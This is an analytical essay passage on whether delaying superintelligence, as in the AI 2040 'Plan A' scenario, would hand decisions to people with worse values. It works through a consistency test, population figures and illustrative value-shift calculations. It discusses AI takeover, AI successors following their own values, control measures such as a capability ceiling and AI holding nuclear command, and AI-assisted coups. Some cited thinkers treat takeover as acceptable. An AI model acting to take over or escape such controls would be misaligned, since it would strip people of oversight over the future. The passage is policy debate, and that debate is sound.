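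Hanson objects in *AI is Acceleration* that descendants have always changed their values and won most conflicts with their ancestors, so preventing this would require "unprecedented powers over descendants". A forum participant warned that a permanent worldwide regime to stop cultural and artificial evolution might be worse than the drift. Another participant hoped to avoid choosing between the two by learning how to judge particular changes before allowing large ones, and thought this knowledge was worth more than the next ten years of a billion-year future. This argument supports delay only if people use the time to learn.

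Barnett has a further reason to discount the astronomical stakes. Preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone it, giving humans some extra centuries rather than the whole future. The commenter who had raised the issue replied that this conclusion holds only if humans are practically certain to lose control eventually. If prevention had even a one in a billion chance of securing human control for good, multiplying that chance by 10²³ lives would still give 10¹⁴ expected lives, more than twelve thousand times the present population. If each of those lives went even 10% better under human control, the expected gain would be equivalent to about 10¹³ lives.

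But someone who thinks AI would run the future 10% better can do the same multiplication and get a result that favours letting AI take over. Large numbers magnify whatever view of the successors someone began with, but they aren't evidence for that view.

### Where Barnett and Hanson stand in 2026

Barnett favours accelerating AI, mainly because of the medical and economic benefits to people alive now. The long-term effects seem to him too hard to predict to outweigh these benefits. In an undated comment, he withholds judgement on whether acceleration is good or bad from a purely utilitarian point of view. He had already objected to species preference in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* in 2024, calling the privileging of human values over AI values "largely arbitrary" from an impartial perspective.

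This position treats later humans and AI alike, since Barnett feels a special attachment to people who exist now and is impartial about everyone who might come after them. But it can't support the argument that a delay would leave the future to worse people, because if being unlike us doesn't make AI successors worse, it doesn't make our grandchildren worse either.

Hanson still holds that people's issues with AI are mostly issues with the future, which AI might only bring sooner, and he published a post called "Don't Other AIs" in September 2026. He has also become more hopeful that AI could cure the cultural drift he fears among humans. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* suggests that people may let capitalism shape AI cultures more freely than their own, and that competition would then keep AI cultures adaptive. Laws that tied AI to human culture would prevent this.

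Hanson therefore also judges humans and AI by one standard, adaptiveness. A commenter quickly pointed out that the obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to do without humans. Competition among AI systems would preserve liberty and the other things Hanson hopes to keep only if those things helped a competitor win.

### The consistency test

Anyone who condemns either later humans or the AI that would arrive without a delay must judge the other by the same standard. Applying the standard to only one of them can lead to a badly wrong conclusion, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

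Suppose a future shaped by the values of today's leaders is worth 100. Without a delay, AI has an 80% chance of doing what today's leaders want and a 20% chance of following values of its own. After a delay, it has a 90% chance of doing what later leaders want. A judge who scores futures by their similarity to today's values gives 95 to one shaped by later humans and 40 to one shaped by AI successors, while a judge who scores by welfare, no matter who enjoys it, happens to give both 100. This example leaves out any harm to people alive now.

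| Later humans scored by | AI successors scored by | Without delay | With delay | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Similarity | 88 | 89.5 | +1.5 |
| Welfare | Welfare | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Similarity | Welfare | 100 | 95.5 | −4.5 |
| Welfare | Similarity | 88 | 94 | +6 |

The mistake in the third row helps opponents of delay, and the one in the fourth helps supporters. Each turns a small difference or a tie into a clear win. Using the same standard doesn't in itself favour either side. If the judge in the first row gave later humans 90 instead of 95, delay would lose by 3.

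An opponent of delay who keeps similarity as the standard has to accept that being succeeded by AI would be a much greater loss than being succeeded by later humans. The case for hurrying then depends on early AI obeying today's leaders, and with the numbers in the first row, the chance of that must be above 82.5% for the case to succeed. The opponent can switch to welfare as the standard, but can then no longer object that people in 2070 will care about different things, and must show that those people will make lives go worse.

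Another response, from a forum participant, is that anyone who wants to preserve the present generation's values should try to keep its members alive, which AI medicine might help to do. This applies the same standard to future humans and AI successors. But people who live for centuries can also change their minds, and rulers who never die are a form of lock-in.

Supporters of delay who reject AI successors for being unlike us have to count drift in human values as a drawback of waiting. If they regard that drift as harmless, they can no longer object to AI merely because it won't share our values. They can still object that it may feel nothing, that it may kill us, or that our grandchildren have a claim on the future. Supporters who judge by welfare alone may have to give up some of these objections too. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies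 might risk human extinction to create a cosmos of blissful AIs. A supporter who finds that prospect appalling, even assuming the AIs would be blissful, cares about something besides welfare and should say what it is.

The test is also useful for views that draw the line somewhere other than between humans and machines. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) accepts the gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings but opposes the creation of "completely alien machine minds". If the standard is that change must be gradual and democratic, Hughes must also oppose a government that remade its citizens by decree during a delay, and would have little reason to object to AI successors that people had chosen freely, step by step. If the standard is how alien the result is, enhancement could fail too, because many small steps, each with majority support, might produce people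 as strange to us as any machine.

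## Checking an argument against delay: a worked example

Someone who opposes delay might say, "Waiting until 2040 would leave the decision to people with worse values." Anyone can check this claim in five steps:

1. Name the values that are supposed to get worse.
2. Estimate how far the delay would move them, ignoring the direction for now.
3. State a standard for better and worse.
4. Sort the movement into decline, improvement and movement on which the standard gives no verdict.
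5. Recompute the cost of the delay, with a range that allows for the unsorted movement.

The population figures below are based on United Nations projections. The figures about values are all assumptions, because nobody has measured the values of 2040, so the results illustrate the method and are not predictions.

### The proposal to wait until 2040

The date comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released in July 2026. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments hold it back until 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes co-author Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that delay "gives society more time to prepare". The comparison is therefore between the people who would decide in 2030 and those who would decide ten years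 later.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would inspect each other's data centres and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans and use them to work on alignment. Meanwhile, people would debate which values the AIs should have. Around 2040, AIs would take over the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons, while human leaders kept making policy. An AI could then refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup.

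So opponents of delay are right to ask who would be choosing values in the late 2030s, but it is less clear how much would depend on the answer. Rodriguez and Cox describe the extra decade as a time for keeping the whole process reversible, and to the extent that this works, less would be locked in.

Alexander also explains why the plan doesn't allow more time. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Either side might also hide about 1.5% of its chips, and a secret project using those chips could gain a decisive advantage in a little over a decade. Training also gets cheaper every year, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to build something dangerous.

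### How many adults would be new

The delay adds the adults who turn 18 between 2030 and 2040, who will be 18 to 27 in 2040. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) gives the number of children under 15 in 2024 as 2.0 billion, or about 133 million for each year of age. Ten years of age make about 1.3 billion people, after allowing for some deaths. As a check, the United Nations' *World Population Highlights 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for people who are 15 to 24 now.

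According to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), the world will have over 9 billion people by 2037, which suggests about 9.2 billion in 2040. If births stay roughly level, 2.4 billion of them will be under 18, leaving 6.8 billion adults. The new adults are then 19% of the total, or roughly 20%.

Comparing 2040 with today gives a larger number, because about 27% of the adults of 2040 are under 18 now. But some of them will turn 18 before 2030 whether or not anyone delays AI.

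### How far the average would move

Suppose the opponent of delay names ten values: helping famine victims abroad, opposing torture, not beating children, care for farm animals, reluctance to go to war, religious observance, deference to elders, having children, loyalty to one's country, and hard work. A survey scores each from 0 to 100. Assume that on every one of them the new adults differ from the average of 2030 by 10 points, and that everyone else shifts by 1 point in the same direction. The average for all adults then moves by

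0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 1 = 2.8 points

New adults account for 2.0 points of this and changes of mind for 0.8. That ratio of 2.5 is at least roughly in line with the analysis of public opinion that Schubert quoted, which put the effect of demographic change at about twice that of people changing their minds.

The sum assumes that the people who die in the 2030s have average values. About a tenth of the adults alive in 2030 will die in that decade, and most of them will be old. If their values were 5 points from the average, in the opposite direction from the young, the total would rise from 2.8 to about 3.2.

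The assumption that existing adults shift by only 1 point is riskier. It might suit an ordinary decade, but in Plan A's 2030s AIs become able to do most white-collar jobs. Astral Codex Ten describes a yearly payment to every citizen that grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A fifty-year-old who lost their career and became rich within two years might well come to care about different things. If existing adults moved by 5 points instead of 1, the average would move by 6. Each extra point of change among them adds 0.8 to the average, compared with 0.2 for new adults. So an opponent of a ten-year delay should worry more about how existing adults will change than about the values of new ones.

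### Sorting the movement

The opponent now needs a standard, and should choose it before anyone forecasts which way each value will go. This example uses a narrow one that people of most outlooks could accept. A change is a decline if it makes people more willing to allow severe pain, early death or violence that they could prevent, whether the victims are humans or animals, and an improvement if it makes them less willing. The standard doesn't cover other changes.

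The directions in this table are also assumptions.

| Value | Movement by 2040 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Helping famine victims abroad | Weaker | Decline |
| Opposing torture | Weaker | Decline |
| Not beating children | Stronger | Improvement |
| Care for farm animals | Stronger | Improvement |
| Reluctance to go to war | Stronger | Improvement |
| Religious observance | Weaker | None |
| Deference to elders | Weaker | None |
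| Having children | Weaker | None |
| Loyalty to one's country | Weaker | None |
| Hard work | Weaker | None |

Counting every change as a loss gives −2.8, which is just the distance score with a minus sign. But of the 2.8 points, only 20% counts as decline (0.56), while 30% counts as improvement (0.84) and 50% has no verdict (1.40). Improvement minus decline is +0.28. The net could range from −1.12, if all the movement without a verdict turned out to be decline, to +1.68, if it all turned out to be improvement.

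The range includes zero, so on these numbers neither the opponent nor the supporter of delay has shown whether the people of 2040 would have better or worse values. A critic who doesn't think the pain of animals counts would move farm animals to "no verdict", and the net would fall from +0.28 to zero. The sum also treats the ten values as equally important. If the two declines mattered twice as much as each of the other changes, the net would be −0.23. The weights are part of the standard, so the opponent has to defend them too, preferably before doing the sum.

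### A delay of fifty years

The AI Futures Project does not propose waiting until 2080, but a delay could last longer than anyone planned. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes one way this might happen. The people who influence the launch will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades may suit them. By then, a new cohort may have taken over, with its own reasons to wait. Some people also want a longer delay from the start. In the discussion of Plan A's announcement, one participant favours plans that might gain 15 to 30 years or more.

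According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. By the late 2070s there will be 2.2 billion people aged 65 or over, and slightly fewer children under 18. That leaves about 8.1 billion adults in 2080. Anyone who was already an adult in 2030 will be at least 68 in 2080, so at least 73% of the adults, rounded here to 75%, will have reached adulthood after 2030.

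We also need a new assumption about distance. Suppose values keep moving steadily in the same directions, so that people who come of age in the first decade of the delay differ from the average of 2030 by 10 points, those of the second decade by 20, and so on up to 50. The new adults then differ by 30 points on average. If the older adults shift by 5 points, the overall average moves by

0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 5 = 23.75 points

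With the same proportions of decline and improvement as before, the net is about +2.4, with a range from −9.5 to +14.3. But we know far less about the 2070s than about the 2030s, so it would be strange to keep the same proportions. If we could sort only a quarter of the movement, as 10% decline and 15% improvement, the range would run from −16.6 to +19.0, so waiting longer increases both the possible loss and the possible gain without showing which side is right.

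Medicine could slow generational replacement. Alexander remarks that people will probably have conquered ageing by 2100 under Plan A. If that happened by about 2040, some 5.6 billion people who were adults in 2030 could still be alive in 2080, alongside roughly 6 billion who became adults after 2030. The new adults would then make up about half of the total instead of three-quarters, so the average would move less.

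### Counting power instead of heads

So far this example has counted every adult equally, but no one would make the decision that way. Under Plan A, the United States and China strike the deal, and Astral Codex Ten describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". According to the United Nations, 59% of the world's young people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Counting everyone equally therefore means that most of the young people counted would have almost no say.

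Young people in any country would have little say over the decision in 2040. For example, an American president must be at least 35, so anyone eligible in 2040 was already an adult by 2023. Suppose new adults hold 2% of the power over the decision and older adults hold the rest. The average, weighted by power, then moves by 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.18 points, less than half as much as when every adult counts equally.

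After fifty years, nearly everyone in power would be new, say 95%. But if most leaders in 2080 were between 50 and 70 years old, they would have come of age in roughly the first two decades of the delay. If the new leaders differed from the 2030 average by 15 points and the remaining 5% differed by 5 points, the average among those in power would have moved 14.5 points, compared with 23.75 when everyone in the population is counted equally.

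| Delay | Weighted by | Movement | Counted as pure loss | Net after sorting | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Head | 2.8 | −2.8 | +0.28 | −1.12 to +1.68 |
| 10 years | Power | 1.18 | −1.18 | +0.12 | −0.47 to +0.71 |
| 50 years | Head | 23.75 | −23.75 | +2.4 | −9.5 to +14.3 |
| 50 years | Power | 14.5 | −14.5 | +1.5 | −5.8 to +8.7 |

The net is positive in every row only because every row uses the same proportions of decline and improvement.

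Power also changes hands between people of the same age, and this could matter more than generational replacement. A president who takes office in 2029 and serves two terms will have left by 2037. China's leader, Xi Jinping, would turn 87 in 2040. If half the power passed to successors who differed from their predecessors by 20 points, that would add 10 points of movement, more than eight times the 1.18 above.

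If the leaders of 2030 are unusually good by some standard, their successors will probably be worse, and the reverse is true if they are unusually bad. So this version of the claim rests on an opinion of the people who will be in charge in 2030, and an opponent of delay should be willing to state that opinion.

### What Bostrom's paper on timing leaves out

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long to wait, but it doesn't settle the matter because it considers only the interests of people who already exist. It leaves the perspective that includes possible future generations for later work, which, according to an opening note in the forum version, "might never get done".

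Bostrom starts from an average of 40 remaining years of life, which successful superintelligence might extend to 1,400. Launching at once would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below about 97%. If waiting makes AI safer, the wait that gives existing people the most expected years is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch is immediate, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If p is 50% and the chance falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, close to Plan A's ten. If p is 5%, it is best to launch immediately. Neither result counts for or against the opponent's claim, because the formula has no term for the values of the people in charge at the time of launch.

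A simpler calculation includes those values. Suppose lock-in is certain, each point of decline makes the future 1% less valuable, and an AI catastrophe leaves nothing of value. With a 50% risk, launching in 2030 has an expected value of 50 out of 100. Ten years of safety work at the same pace lowers the risk to about 17.4% and raises the expected value to 82.6. Reducing that by 2.8% for worse values leaves 80.3.

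On these assumptions, a ten-year delay is far better than none, even if all the movement in values is a loss. Worse values would make that delay worse than none only if the initial risk were below about 4.2%. A fifty-year delay, with all 23.75 points counted as loss, gives 76, which is better than no delay but worse than a ten-year delay.

This sum leaves out every danger other than AI, as well as the people who would die while waiting, who are Bostrom's main concern. Scoring a catastrophe at zero is also a judgement about AI successors, so under the consistency test we have to judge them by the same standard as the people of 2040.

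Bostrom comes closer to the question of values when he lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause might cause a recession, he says, after which people would see the world as a fight over limited resources and become more tribal. Alexander instead expects an enormous boom. If people grow more hostile to outsiders when they feel threatened, as Buchanan and Powell think, a recession would weaken concern for famine victims abroad and a boom might strengthen it. Forecasting values for 2040 therefore requires forecasting the economy under the particular delay being considered.

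### How the check can go wrong

The easiest way to spoil the check is to choose the standard after seeing the table. A traditionalist could call all five unsorted changes declines and get −1.12, while someone who values personal freedom above everything could call them improvements and get +1.68. Either might hold the standard sincerely, but if they chose it to get that result, the sum only reflects their original opinion. It helps to write down the standard first, along with the changes that would count against one's own side, and to test it on a period whose outcome is known, such as 1976 to 2026, to see whether one can accept the results.

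In the example, two of the ten values decline by the stated standard, even if the person who noticed was prejudiced against the young. Supporters of delay would therefore be wrong to dismiss every warning as presentist bias.

Both sides can misread the movement that has no verdict, which means that the standard can't rank the change or that nobody has yet worked out how it applies. Treating this movement as zero makes the net of +0.28 look like good news, although the movement without a verdict, at 1.40 points, is five times as large. If three of the five changes without a verdict turned out to be declines and two to be improvements, the net would be zero. With four declines and one improvement, it would be −0.56. The net alone doesn't show whether the future is nearly neutral or almost entirely unjudged.

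The check would also miss a coup, because a small group can seize power in a week without any change in the average citizen's values. Bostrom lists several ways a pause might make this more likely. If governments exempt national security from a pause, work on AI could move into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and more risk of an AI-assisted coup. The apparatus that enforces a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. The moral fervour that Dai feared could also carry a movement into power.

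Suppose that whoever seized power had values 60 points worse by the stated standard. Each extra percentage point of risk then adds 0.6 points of expected loss, so a delay that raised the chance of a seizure from 3% to 5% would add 1.2 points. That is slightly more than 1.12, the net loss by head for a ten-year delay if all the unsorted movement turned out to be decline. But the opponent has to compare the risk of a seizure with a delay to the risk without one, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the two likely outcomes of an uncontrolled race are oligarchy and extinction. If the chance of a seizure were 5% with the race and only 3% with the delay, the 1.2 points would count in favour of waiting.
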